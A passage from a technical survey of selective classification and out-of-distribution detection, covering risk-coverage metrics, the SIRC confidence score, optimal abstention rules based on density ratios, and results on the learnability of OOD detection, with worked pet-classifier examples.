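| B | 3 | 90% | 0.22 | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.08 |
| C | 1, 10 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
| D | 4, 5, 7 | 70% | 0.48 | 0.242 | 0.177 | 0.17 |

B has a lower AURC than A, even though its confidence score ranks worse than guessing, because B is more accurate. Preferring B can be right for a user, since B makes fewer errors than A at coverage 0.8 and above, and A is better only at coverage 0.3. But B's lower AURC doesn't show that its confidence score is good. AUROC measures how well the score ranks, and A's AUROC is much higher.

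C is more accurate than D and has a slightly higher AUROC, but its AURC is worse. Almost all of C's AURC comes from the single error ranked first. Traub and colleagues require that a measure improve whenever accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. AURC and excess AURC fail this test, while AUGRC passes it and puts C ahead of D. F1-AUC, which Malinin and colleagues proposed in 2021, also fails the test. With a perfect ranking, it peaks at about 0.71 for a classifier that is right 56% of the time and falls to 0.61 for one that is always right.

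However, ranking D above C, as AURC does, makes sense for some users. D makes no errors at coverage 0.3 or below, whereas C's most confident answer is wrong. A hospital that acts only on the most confident tenth of diagnoses should prefer D. AUGRC gives these low coverage levels little weight because it multiplies selective risk by coverage. Traub and colleagues suggest computing the area over only part of the range when some coverage levels are irrelevant to an application.

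### How often the choice changes the result

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers, wildlife photographs, tissue slides and a set of broad ImageNet categories called BREEDS. The scores included MSP, the entropy of the output, versions of both averaged over Monte Carlo dropout runs, and several that a network learns during training. They resampled each test set 500 times and averaged the ranks, to check that chance differences in the test data did not explain the results. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three in the ranking on five of the six datasets.

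The practical effect can be smaller than this suggests. On the original BREEDS test set, plain MSP rose from sixth place to fourth and its dropout version fell from third to seventh. But their AUGRCs were 0.00686 and 0.00689, a difference of three wrong answers per 100,000 inputs, and three other scores were within the same range. None of the 13 scores beat plain MSP in every experiment, which agrees with the broader comparison by Pugnana and colleagues.

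A more serious disagreement occurred on CIFAR-10. One of the 13 scores uses an extra output for abstaining, which the DeepGamblers training method adds to the network. The classifier with this score was more accurate than the one with dropout entropy, and its ranking had a higher AUROC, but its AURC was worse. Switching from AURC to AUGRC moved the DeepGamblers score from eighth place to third and dropout entropy from fifth to seventh.

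The DeepGamblers classifier made 446 errors on the test images. Only four were among the most confident 27% of its answers, but these four produced the peaks in selective risk that raised its AURC. Traub and colleagues inspected the most confident errors of both classifiers and found ambiguous images and mislabeled ones. AURC may therefore penalize a classifier heavily for a few confident answers that were reasonable or even correct, so the most confident errors are worth inspecting before trusting a small difference in AURC.

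### Why real rankings fall short of perfect

Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap between a real curve and a perfect ranking to five causes:

- Label noise: some inputs are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier gets some of them wrong.
- Model limits: the network is too simple to learn the best decision rule.
- Ranking error: the confidence score puts some unreliable answers ahead of more reliable ones.
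- Finite data: a small test set gives a noisy estimate of the curve.
- Imperfect training and distribution shift.

They first varied label noise and model limits on an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. The accuracy-coverage curve fell when they scattered the points so that the crescents overlapped, and when they replaced a small neural network with logistic regression, which can only draw a straight boundary. The curve was also lower for the CIFAR photographs on which human labellers disagreed most. The gap widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 images more severely, and when they gave a cancer classifier tissue slides from a different hospital.

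Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), compares three networks on CIFAR-100, from a small convolutional network (CNN) to the much larger WideResNet-50, each with four ways of obtaining a confidence score. Self-adaptive training adjusts the labels of uncertain examples during training. The ensemble averages five separately trained networks. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

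| Network | Method | Excess AURC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | MSP | 0.086 | 0.142 |
| Small CNN | Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.008 |
| Small CNN | Self-adaptive training | 0.081 | 0.116 |
| Small CNN | Ensemble | 0.065 | 0.019 |
| ResNet-18 | MSP | 0.033 | 0.052 |
| ResNet-18 | Temperature scaling | 0.033 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-18 | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.034 |
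| ResNet-18 | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| WideResNet-50 | MSP | 0.031 | 0.066 |
| WideResNet-50 | Temperature scaling | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| WideResNet-50 | Self-adaptive training | 0.028 | 0.046 |
| WideResNet-50 | Ensemble | 0.026 | 0.030 |

For the small CNN, temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but about 1% of the excess AURC. The ensemble reduced excess AURC by 24%. Moving from the small CNN to ResNet-18 reduced it by 62%, far more than any change of method.

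Some of these improvements come from higher accuracy rather than better ranking, because excess AURC tends to fall as accuracy rises, and larger networks and ensembles are usually more accurate. Rabanser and Papernot tested two Gemma 3 language models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from ARC Challenge and from MMLU, which covers many school and professional subjects. Their results can be used to separate the two effects. The fifth column below gives the excess AURC of a random ranking at the same accuracy a, which is −a · ln a, and the last column divides the observed excess by that value.

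| Test | Model | Accuracy | Excess AURC | Excess of a random ranking | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge | 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.35 |
| ARC Challenge | 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.35 |
| MMLU | 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.37 |

Rabanser and Papernot conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap, and the larger model does have a lower excess AURC on both tests. But the ratio hardly changes. The larger model answers more questions correctly, but its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than the smaller model's does. Cattelan and Silva proposed this ratio in 2023 as normalized AURC. It weights confident errors as heavily as AURC does.

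Label noise had a much larger effect. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the excess AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. A random ranking has an expected excess of at most 0.368 at any accuracy, so the model's confidence was of little use on the noisiest questions. Accuracy probably also explains part of the difference, since a model that gets nearly every easy question right can have only a small excess on them.

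### What temperature scaling can and cannot reorder

With two classes, temperature scaling can't change the MSP ranking. MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same constant T leaves the gaps in the same order.

With three or more classes, MSP also depends on how many labels are close behind the top one. Suppose the pet classifier labels two photographs "cat". In the first, the raw output for "cat" is 1 ahead of both "dog" and "rabbit". In the second, it is 0.2 ahead of "dog" and 4 ahead of "rabbit". The MSPs are 0.576 and 0.544, so the first photograph ranks higher. With T = 2, they become 0.452 and 0.490, and the order reverses. The higher temperature gives more probability to labels that are well behind, which lowers the first photograph's MSP more because it has two such labels and the second has one.

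Two inputs can swap places in the ranking only if they have similar confidence but different patterns of rival labels. Most pairs don't meet this condition, so the curve barely moves. Even when two inputs swap, the new order is based on the same raw outputs as the old one. An ensemble adds information about whether networks with different starting points agree, and self-adaptive training changes the network itself.

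Some recalibration methods reorder inputs more freely, but this can make the ranking worse. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* included among its ways to reduce the gap adaptive binning and vector scaling, which adjusts each class's output separately. Two months later, Rabanser and Papernot advised against both, citing a 2024 study in which Le-Coz and colleagues found that histogram binning and vector scaling harm the ranking.

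### A flaw in the bound on the gap

Rabanser and Papernot also present their list of causes as a theorem. For a problem with two labels, 0 and 1, let η be the probability that an input's label is 1, and η_h the probability that the model's label for it is right. Apart from an allowance for finite data, the gap at a given coverage is supposed to be no larger than the sum of three terms:

label noise = average of 1 − max(η, 1 − η) over the answered inputs

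model limits = average of |η_h − η| over the answered inputs

ranking error = average η_h for the best possible selection − average η_h for the answered inputs

The middle term is wrong as printed, both in the paper and in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*. Suppose label 1 has a probability of 0.2 for every input and the model always predicts 1. The model is right 20% of the time, whichever inputs it answers. At coverage 0.1, the perfect-ranking curve is at 100%, because ranking by the actual outcomes would select only right answers, so the gap is 0.8. But η and η_h are both 0.2, so the term for model limits is zero. The ranking term is also zero, since all inputs are equally reliable, and label noise contributes 0.2. The theorem's upper bound on the gap is therefore 0.2, which is less than the actual gap.

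The same mistake shows up when we swap the names of the two labels. The model and its errors stay the same, but η becomes 0.8 and the middle term rises from zero to 0.6. A measure of the model's limits shouldn't depend on which label is called 1.

The bound holds if the middle term is instead the best possible accuracy minus the model's accuracy, max(η, 1 − η) − η_h, averaged over the answered inputs. In the example, this is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and adding 0.2 for label noise gives 0.8, which equals the gap.

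The repaired bound is weak, though. The terms for label noise and model limits now add up to the selective risk, because together they cover every error among the answers. The gap can't exceed the selective risk anyway, since even a perfect ranking can't be more than 100% accurate, so adding the ranking term only loosens the bound. For a classifier with a true error rate of 30%, the terms add up to 0.3 at full coverage, where the gap is always zero, so they can't be the "error budget" that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* describes, in which each term accounts for a share of the gap. The evidence that the five causes matter comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

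## Image classifiers that meet objects they were never taught

Most of the measures in the previous section assume that every test image shows one of the classifier's classes, but a deployed classifier also receives pictures of other things. In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) give the example of a classifier that tells lions from tigers. It should have low confidence on a tiger it mistakes for a lion, on a leopard and on an airplane, because all three answers would be wrong. They call detecting all such cases unknown detection, and they tested existing methods on it. Methods that were good at detecting misclassifications did poorly on OOD images, and popular OOD detectors could make a classifier worse at detecting its own misclassifications.

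Xia and Bouganis studied the same task in 2022. They renamed it SCOD to emphasize the classifier's answers and looked for the cause of the conflict.

### Three groups of inputs

Xia and Bouganis divide inputs into in-distribution (ID) inputs that the classifier labels correctly, ID inputs that it mislabels, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. They count only semantic shifts as OOD.

| Task | Should score high | Should score low |
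|---|---|---|
| Selective classification on ID inputs | correct ID | misclassified ID |
| OOD detection | correct ID, misclassified ID | OOD |
| SCOD | correct ID | misclassified ID, OOD |

OOD detection and SCOD disagree only about the misclassified ID inputs.

The two kinds of mistake may have different costs, so the loss on an answered input has a weight β between 0 and 1:

loss = 0 for a correct ID input

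loss = β for a misclassified ID input

loss = 1 − β for an OOD input

Selective risk is still the average loss on answered inputs. With β = 0.5, both mistakes add the same loss. With β = 0.75, calling a cat a rabbit adds three times as much loss as calling a car a rabbit. The risk also depends on α, the share of all inputs that are ID. Whoever deploys the system can choose β, but α depends on what people send to it and is usually unknown.

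### How a better OOD detector can be a worse filter

Suppose the pet classifier receives six pets and two cars, and labels four of the pets correctly. Two confidence scores rank the eight inputs as follows, highest first:

- Score A: right, right, right, right, car, wrong, car, wrong
- Score B: right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, car, car

Score B is a perfect OOD detector, with an AUROC of 1. Score A has an AUROC of 0.75, because it puts three of the twelve pairs of a pet and a car in the wrong order. The results are reversed for SCOD. Score A ranks all four correctly labelled pets above everything else and has an AUROC of 1, while score B has 0.75. Both scores rank every car below every correctly labelled pet, so score B is better at OOD detection only because it ranks the two misclassified pets higher, among the correctly labelled ones.

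The AUROC for OOD detection is an average over the two kinds of ID input:

AUROC (ID against OOD) = accuracy · AUROC (correct ID against OOD) + error rate · AUROC (misclassified ID against OOD)

A score can raise the second term by giving more confidence to images the classifier gets wrong. Xia and Bouganis found that this is largely how existing OOD detectors improve on MSP.

They compared MSP with three scores designed for OOD detection. All three use values computed before the softmax layer, either the network's raw outputs (logits) or the numbers in its last hidden layer (features).

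- Energy is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits.
- GradNorm multiplies the total size of the features by the distance between the softmax probabilities and an even spread over the classes.
- ViM is Energy minus a multiple of the Residual, the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training data.

Energy shows why leaving the softmax behind can hurt. It follows from the definitions that

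Energy = largest logit − log(MSP)

so if two images have the same largest logit, the one with the lower MSP has the higher Energy. Suppose the logits for cat, dog and rabbit are 10, 0 and 0 for one photograph, and 10, 10 and 0 for another. The first is clearly a cat, with an MSP of almost 1. The second could equally be a cat or a dog, and its MSP is 0.5. Their Energies are 10.0 and 10.7, so Energy ranks the ambiguous photograph higher. That can be right for an OOD detector, since the photograph probably does show a pet, but the label has only an even chance of being correct.

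### The experiment

Xia and Bouganis trained three networks, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2, on about 250,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes that Kim and colleagues had selected. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the results. ResNet-50 mislabelled 19.0% of the ID test images, DenseNet-121 17.2% and MobileNetV2 21.4%. They applied every score to the same trained networks, so the predicted labels were identical and only their ranking differed between scores.

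The OOD images came from nine datasets, ranging from ImageNet classes that resemble the 200 ID classes to random noise. The table gives the ResNet-50 results, with the OOD columns averaged over the nine datasets. The last two columns use the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly labelled ID images.

| Score | AUROC, correct against misclassified ID | AUROC, correct ID against OOD | Misclassified ID accepted | OOD accepted |
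|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.904 | 0.910 | 52.1% | 43.3% |
| Energy | 0.821 | 0.921 | 69.8% | 35.3% |
| ViM | 0.806 | 0.923 | 78.1% | 38.1% |
| GradNorm | 0.602 | 0.852 | 87.9% | 44.4% |

Compared with MSP, Energy and ViM are about 0.01 better at separating correct ID images from OOD images, but 0.08 to 0.10 worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. GradNorm is worse than MSP at both, and not far above guessing at the second. Differences between training runs don't explain the losses, because two standard deviations of the first column came to only 0.003 for MSP and 0.006 for Energy.

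The small gains on OOD images also depend on the network. With DenseNet-121, all three scores were worse than MSP at separating correct ID images from OOD images, and GradNorm's AUROC for errors was 0.502.

The mechanism is clearest on iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living species. At the same threshold, MSP and Energy accepted almost the same share of these images, 33.2% and 31.7%. Energy still looks better in a standard OOD test on this dataset because it ranks the misclassified ID images closer to the correctly classified ones.

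A change in training can have a similar effect. Li, Sha and colleagues trained two smaller networks on CIFAR-100, one in the ordinary way and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of training images into one another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD. But its AURC on CIFAR-100 was worse, and it also did worse than the ordinary network when they scored errors and OOD images together.

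### SIRC: adding a second score

Xia and Bouganis wanted to keep the softmax ranking of ID images and use information from the features only where it helps. Their method, softmax information retaining combination (SIRC), takes a main score S₁ and a second score S₂:

C = −(S₁max − S₁) · (1 + exp(−b · (S₂ − a)))

S₁ is either MSP or the negative entropy of the softmax output, and S₁max is its maximum value. S₂ is either the total size of the features or the negative of the Residual. A higher C means more confidence. On their own, the S₂ scores don't help detect errors, with AUROCs of 0.48 for ResNet-50, but they can carry information about whether an image is OOD.

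The parameters a and b come from ID data alone. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of S₂ on the training images, then

a = μ − 3σ

b = 1/σ

When MSP is the main score, the first bracket is 1 − MSP, the distance from full confidence. The second bracket multiplies this distance by a penalty that depends on how far S₂ lies below its usual range.

| S₂ relative to the ID average | Penalty factor |
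|---|---|
| one standard deviation above | 1.02 |
| average | 1.05 |
| one standard deviation below | 1.14 |
| three standard deviations below | 2.00 |
| five standard deviations below | 8.39 |

An image with an MSP of 0.9 is 0.1 short of full confidence. If its S₂ is five standard deviations below average, that gap grows to 0.84, and the image ranks the same as one with an average S₂ and an MSP of only 0.20.

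The factor is close to 1 for all ordinary values of S₂. If S₂ doesn't separate some kind of OOD image from ID images, both get nearly the same factor, and the ranking stays close to that of MSP. In a plot with S₁ on the horizontal axis and S₂ on the vertical axis, the boundary between answering and refusing is an S-shaped curve. It is almost vertical where S₂ is high, so only S₁ matters there, and it bends towards higher S₁ as S₂ drops.

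Simpler combinations don't have this property. In a weighted sum such as ViM, S₂ affects the ranking equally everywhere. With a product such as GradNorm, adding a constant to every S₂ changes the ranking. In SIRC, the constant would raise the parameter a by the same amount and cancel out.

The formula is weak when the network is almost certain, because multiplying a tiny distance by a moderate penalty still gives a tiny distance. An OOD image with an MSP of 0.9999 needs an S₂ almost twelve standard deviations below average to rank level with an ordinary image at 0.5. SIRC is a heuristic. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) confirm in *SCOD* that it works well in practice, but prove that it is not optimal.

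### What SIRC gains and what it costs

The next table shows each main score alone and with each second score, again for ResNet-50.

| Main score | Second score | AUROC, correct against misclassified ID | AUROC, correct ID against OOD | OOD accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | none | 0.904 | 0.910 | 43.3% |
| MSP | feature size | 0.903 | 0.915 | 40.3% |
| MSP | Residual | 0.904 | 0.926 | 35.0% |
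| Entropy | none | 0.901 | 0.918 | 38.2% |
| Entropy | feature size | 0.900 | 0.922 | 35.9% |
| Entropy | Residual | 0.901 | 0.934 | 30.1% |

Adding the second score barely affects error detection. The AUROC fell by less than 0.002 in every combination on all three networks, and more than half of the misclassified images still pass at this threshold.

The best version, entropy with the Residual, accepts 13 points fewer OOD images than MSP. Replacing MSP with entropy accounts for five of those points, and SIRC for the rest. However, entropy can be worse than MSP at detecting errors. On a larger network trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, Xia and Bouganis found that its AUROC for errors was 0.835, against 0.864 for MSP. Combining MSP with the Residual gave nearly the same AUROC for errors as MSP alone, 0.863, and raised the AUROC for OOD images from 0.892 to 0.929, so it was the better choice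 for a system that also has to detect its own errors.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets. The table gives the share of OOD images that ResNet-50 accepted with each score. SIRC here means entropy combined with the Residual.

| OOD images | MSP | Energy | ViM | Entropy | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ImageNet-200 (classes similar to the 200) | 59.7% | 68.7% | 80.3% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
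| Caltech-45 (objects from other classes) | 42.7% | 38.6% | 54.7% | 37.2% | 36.8% |
| Openimage-O (varied photographs) | 43.6% | 46.3% | 43.8% | 40.1% | 36.4% |
| iNaturalist (living species) | 33.2% | 31.7% | 57.0% | 28.0% | 28.5% |
| Textures | 36.6% | 22.5% | 7.6% | 30.8% | 15.7% |
| Colonoscopy (video frames) | 26.5% | 14.2% | 44.6% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Colorectal (tissue slides) | 30.3% | 5.0% | 8.8% | 23.4% | 20.4% |
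| Noise | 56.8% | 29.1% | 0.3% | 51.6% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-O (images chosen to fool a network) | 59.8% | 61.9% | 46.2% | 57.0% | 50.8% |

Noise and textures account for 84% of SIRC's average gain over entropy. Without the noise images, which few deployed classifiers are likely to receive, the gain falls from 8.2 points to 3.4.

SIRC with the Residual as its second score did not improve on entropy for Near-ImageNet-200, iNaturalist or Colonoscopy. The Residual is worse than guessing on all three, with AUROCs between 0.38 and 0.44, because it is usually smaller for the OOD images than for correct ID images. SIRC loses only about half a point as a result, but ViM, which depends on the same Residual, accepts 30 percentage points more of the colonoscopy frames than Energy. Using feature size as the second score lowers the share of iNaturalist images accepted from 28.0% to 25.1%. Neither second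 score helps on Near-ImageNet-200.

Other scores beat SIRC on particular datasets. For example, Energy does better on the tissue slides and ViM does better on textures. But SIRC is never much worse than the softmax score it starts from, which matters when nobody knows in advance what kind of OOD image will arrive.

### Choosing a score for a given mix of inputs

Xia and Bouganis plotted selective risk while varying α and β. MSP was best when α or β was close to 1, since errors on ID images then make up nearly all the risk. The other scores caught up as OOD images became more common or were penalized more heavily. SIRC with entropy and the Residual beat MSP most consistently.

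The results above are enough to calculate error rates for a given mix. Let e be the classifier's error rate on ID images, M the share of misclassified ID images accepted and O the share of OOD images accepted. If the threshold accepts 95% of correctly labelled images, then

wrong answers = α · e · M + (1 − α) · O

right answers = α · (1 − e) · 0.95

The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of answers. With β = 0.5, it is twice the selective risk. The table uses the ResNet-50 figures and weights the nine OOD datasets equally.

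| ID share α | MSP | Energy | ViM | GradNorm | SIRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 11.4% | 14.7% | 16.2% | 17.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.9 | 16.1% | 18.3% | 19.9% | 22.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.7 | 27.0% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 31.7% | 23.1% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 38.7% | 40.8% | 44.3% | 34.4% |

SIRC outperforms MSP once OOD images make up about 3% of the inputs, and Energy outperforms MSP at about 30%. The crossover for Energy depends on the threshold, and it is above 60% when measured by AUROC, which covers all thresholds.

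These points also depend on the penalty assigned to each kind of error. If half of the inputs are OOD, MSP has a lower selective risk than SIRC only if the penalty for an error on an ID image is almost seven times the penalty for answering on an OOD image. MSP has a lower selective risk than Energy once that ratio exceeds about 1.7.

The choice of score matters less than the proportion of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. With the threshold unchanged, SIRC's error rate rises from 11.8% on in-distribution images alone to 34.4% when half of the inputs are OOD.

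How many OOD images each method accepts also depends on the kind of image. Xia and Bouganis grouped Near-ImageNet-200, Caltech-45, Openimage-O and iNaturalist as "close", and textures, noise and the two medical datasets as "far". On the far group, MSP accepts 38% of the images on average, Energy 18%, and ViM and SIRC 15% each. On the close group, MSP accepts 45%, Energy 46%, ViM 59% and SIRC 40%. Energy and ViM therefore have a higher risk than MSP on the close group for all values of α and β.

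Li, Sha and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 with separate thresholds for the two scores. Adding an OOD score to MSP helped a lot on far-OOD images but only slightly on near-OOD ones. Combining the scores differently is therefore unlikely to solve the near-OOD problem unless the scores themselves improve. On Near-ImageNet-200, ResNet-50 accepted more than half of the images with every score that Xia and Bouganis tried.

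## The optimal rule for refusing both errors and unfamiliar inputs

Xia and Bouganis designed SIRC to behave sensibly, without deriving it from a definition of the best possible filter. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) started from such a definition in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They worked out a rule for which inputs a system should refuse if all the true probabilities were known, then looked for ways to approximate it.

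### Deriving the rule

A selective classifier that also receives OOD inputs can go wrong in three ways, each with its own cost:

- refusing an ID input costs c_in
- answering an OOD input costs c_out
- giving an ID input the wrong label costs 1 − c_in − c_out

The three costs add up to 1, so only their relative sizes matter. Correctly labelling an ID input or refusing an OOD input has zero cost. The cost c_in applies to every refused ID input, even one the classifier would have mislabelled.

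Let P_in(x) and P_out(x) be the probabilities of drawing the input x from the ID source and from the OOD source, and let p be the probability that the top label is right if x is ID. For that one input, the two options add the following amounts to the expected cost:

refusing: c_in · P_in(x)

answering: (1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(x) · (1 − p) + c_out · P_out(x)

As in Chow's rule, the decision on one input doesn't affect the others, so the system should take the cheaper option each time. Dividing both amounts by P_in(x) gives the optimal rule, which is to refuse x when

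(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − p) + c_out · P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c_in

If P_in(x) is zero, the input can only be OOD and the system should refuse it. The fraction P_out(x)/P_in(x) is the density ratio. A ratio of 5 means that inputs like x are five times as common in the OOD source as in the ID source. The ratio doesn't depend on how often the system receives OOD inputs. The costs account for that frequency, so c_out should be larger when OOD inputs are more frequent.

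Suppose c_in is 0.2 and c_out is 0.1, which leaves 0.7 for a wrong label. The table applies the rule to three of the pet classifier's inputs.

| Input | p | Density ratio | Cost from possible error | Cost from OOD | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.010 | 0.290 | refuse |
| Car | 0.99 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.500 | 0.507 | refuse |
| Ordinary dog | 0.85 | 0.2 | 0.105 | 0.020 | 0.125 | answer |

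No threshold on p alone gives these three decisions, because any threshold low enough to accept the dog also accepts the car. A threshold on the density ratio alone fails too, because any threshold that accepts the dog also accepts the blurred cat.

The rule can also be read as a minimum confidence p for answering, which rises with the density ratio. With these costs, the minimum is 0.71 when the ratio is 0 and 0.86 when it is 1. Above a ratio of 2, the system should refuse however confident it is.

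Two older rules are special cases. If answering an OOD input carries no penalty (c_out = 0), the density ratio drops out and the rule reduces to Chow's rule, under which the system should refuse when 1 − p is greater than c_in/(1 − c_in), the penalty for a refusal relative to that for an error. If a wrong label carries no penalty (c_in + c_out = 1), p drops out and the rule reduces to the ideal OOD detector, under which the system should refuse when the density ratio is greater than c_in/c_out.

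### An unseen class that leaves MSP unchanged

MSP estimates p and has no term for the density ratio. It could still work if OOD inputs reliably had low values of p. Narasimhan and colleagues show that MSP can fail even in a setting that looks favourable to it, where the OOD inputs are one more class missing from the training data.

Suppose a classifier has learned nine of ten classes, and those nine are equally likely for any given image. One image has a 10% chance of belonging to the unseen class, which leaves 10% for each known class. Another has a 91% chance, which leaves 1% for each. The classifier has to divide its whole probability among the nine known classes, so it gives each of them 11.1% for both images. MSP is therefore the same for both, and any threshold on it accepts both or refuses both. If the unseen class makes up half of all inputs, the two images have density ratios of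 0.11 and 10.1.

MSP can also rank two images in the wrong order. Suppose foxes are the unseen class for the pet classifier. One photograph has a 60% chance of showing a fox, 30% a cat, and 5% each for a dog and a rabbit. The classifier leaves out the fox, so "cat" gets 30/40, or 75%. A second photograph has a 5% chance of showing a fox, 60% a cat, 30% a dog and 5% a rabbit, so "cat" gets 60/95, or 63%. The probable fox ranks above the probable cat because MSP only measures the share "cat" has among the known animals. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the largest logit, and the gap between the two highest probabilities, can make the same error.

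These cases prove that MSP can be arbitrarily bad, but not that it usually is. In Xia and Bouganis's experiments, MSP performed nearly as well as scores designed for OOD detection.

### Setting a minimum share of ID inputs to accept

The three costs are no easier to name than the single cost in Chow's rule. Narasimhan and colleagues therefore also let the user set a maximum abstention rate over all inputs, together with the relative cost of answering an OOD input, and search for values of c_in and c_out that fit. Franc and colleagues fix a different quantity, the minimum share t of ID inputs that the system must accept. Subject to that minimum, the system should make the following sum as small as possible, where the weight w is between 0 and 1:

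(1 − w) · selective risk on ID inputs + w · share of OOD inputs accepted

Accepting more than the share t never helps. Refusing some of the accepted inputs at random would leave the selective risk unchanged and let fewer OOD inputs through. The best system therefore accepts exactly t, and its selective risk is its total error on accepted ID inputs divided by this constant. Accepting an input x then adds

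(1 − w)/t · P_in(x) · (1 − p) + w · P_out(x)

to the sum, and contributes P_in(x) towards the required share. The cheapest way to reach the share is to accept the inputs that add the least per unit of P_in(x). Dividing by P_in(x) and rescaling gives the score

s(x) = (1 − p) + w · t/(1 − w) · P_out(x)/P_in(x)

The system answers when s(x) is below a threshold, which can be set using ID data alone. For losses other than right-or-wrong scoring, the expected loss replaces 1 − p. If many inputs have exactly the threshold score, the system may have to accept some of them at random to reach t.

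This is a weighted sum like the earlier one. With w = 0.5 and t = 0.9, the density ratio has a weight of 0.9, and the dog scores 0.33, the blurred cat 0.49 and the car 4.51. In the earlier example, dividing the rule by 0.7 gives the ratio a weight of 0.14.

Franc and colleagues prefer to fix the share of ID inputs accepted because neither that share nor the sum they minimize depends on the proportion of OOD inputs, which can change from day to day. But this doesn't limit the total number of refusals. If 1,000 pets arrive and the system refuses 100, the staff have 100 cases to check. If 1,000 cars also arrive and the system correctly refuses them all, the staff have 1,100. A team with a fixed number of reviewers may prefer to cap total refusals.

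SIRC can't produce the optimal rule even when its two inputs are ideal, because the optimal boundary in a plot of 1 − p against the density ratio is a straight line and SIRC's is a curve. At p = 1, SIRC answers however high the density ratio is, while the optimal rule, a weighted sum, refuses once the ratio is high enough.

### Why ID data are not enough

Labelled ID data can be used to estimate p, but the density ratio also depends on P_out, which those data give no information about. Franc and colleagues proved that no method that learns from ID data alone can come close to the optimal SCOD system for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, however many examples it has.

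A small case shows why. Suppose that half of the ID photographs show cats and half show rabbits, that the classifier labels them all correctly, and that it has to accept at least half of them. There are two possible situations:

- Every OOD input is a toy cat that looks exactly like a real one. The best system accepts the rabbits and refuses everything that looks like a cat.
- Every OOD input is a toy rabbit that looks exactly like a real one. The best system accepts the cats and refuses everything that looks like a rabbit.

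The best system in each situation accepts no OOD inputs. But the training photographs are the same in both, so a learning method can't determine which system to return. If its system accepts 30% of the cats, it has to accept at least 70% of the rabbits to reach one half, and it then accepts at least 70% of the toy rabbits in the second situation. Any split accepts at least half of the OOD inputs in one of the two situations, and training on more photographs of real pets doesn't change this.

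In the published proof, Franc and colleagues instead argue that a method able to learn SCOD could also learn ordinary OOD detection with fixed costs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of a 2022 paper, proves that such OOD detection can't be learned in general. Where ID and OOD inputs look alike, the best decision depends on how common the OOD inputs are, and ID data contain no information about that. One step of the proof by Franc and colleagues seems incomplete, because it uses the threshold on s(x) as one of the costs. That threshold changes with the distributions, whereas the earlier theorem keeps the costs fixed. The argument from the toy animals doesn't need this step.

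### Assumptions that make learning possible

The theorem covers every pair of distributions, including ones constructed to be difficult, so a method may still succeed under assumptions that exclude some of them. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) studied which assumptions are enough for OOD detection, but did not consider whether the classifier's labels are right.

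| Assumption | Can ID data suffice? |
|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs never overlap | no |
| They are always more than a fixed distance apart | yes |
| They never overlap, and either the ID or the OOD density is smooth | yes |
| They never overlap, and the ID inputs fill a convex region (one without dents or holes) | no, with two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the ID distribution has a density | yes |

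In the first row, a perfect detector exists because there is no overlap, but a finite set of pet photographs isn't enough to identify it. Many different boundaries around the pets fit the same photographs, and an OOD source could lie just beyond any of them.

This problem is solvable if we know that every OOD input is more than a distance τ from every ID input. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example then never accepts an OOD input, and it accepts more of the ID inputs as examples accumulate. The number of examples it needs can depend on the distribution. In the second and third rows, a single sample size works for all distributions if the ID region also has a limited diameter, but in the last row no single size works for all distributions, even with that limit.

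A clear gap between the pets and far-OOD inputs is plausible, at least in the feature space of a well-trained network. Fang and colleagues likewise find that OOD detection is learnable for images when the OOD images differ clearly from the ID images in class and style. There may be no gap between the pets and near-OOD inputs such as foxes. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one OOD detector to work everywhere.

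### Plugging in existing scores

Narasimhan and colleagues propose two practical methods. The first uses only ID data. It estimates p with MSP and estimates P_in(x)/P_out(x), the inverse of the density ratio, with an existing OOD score. They prove that the resulting system is nearly optimal if both estimates are accurate.

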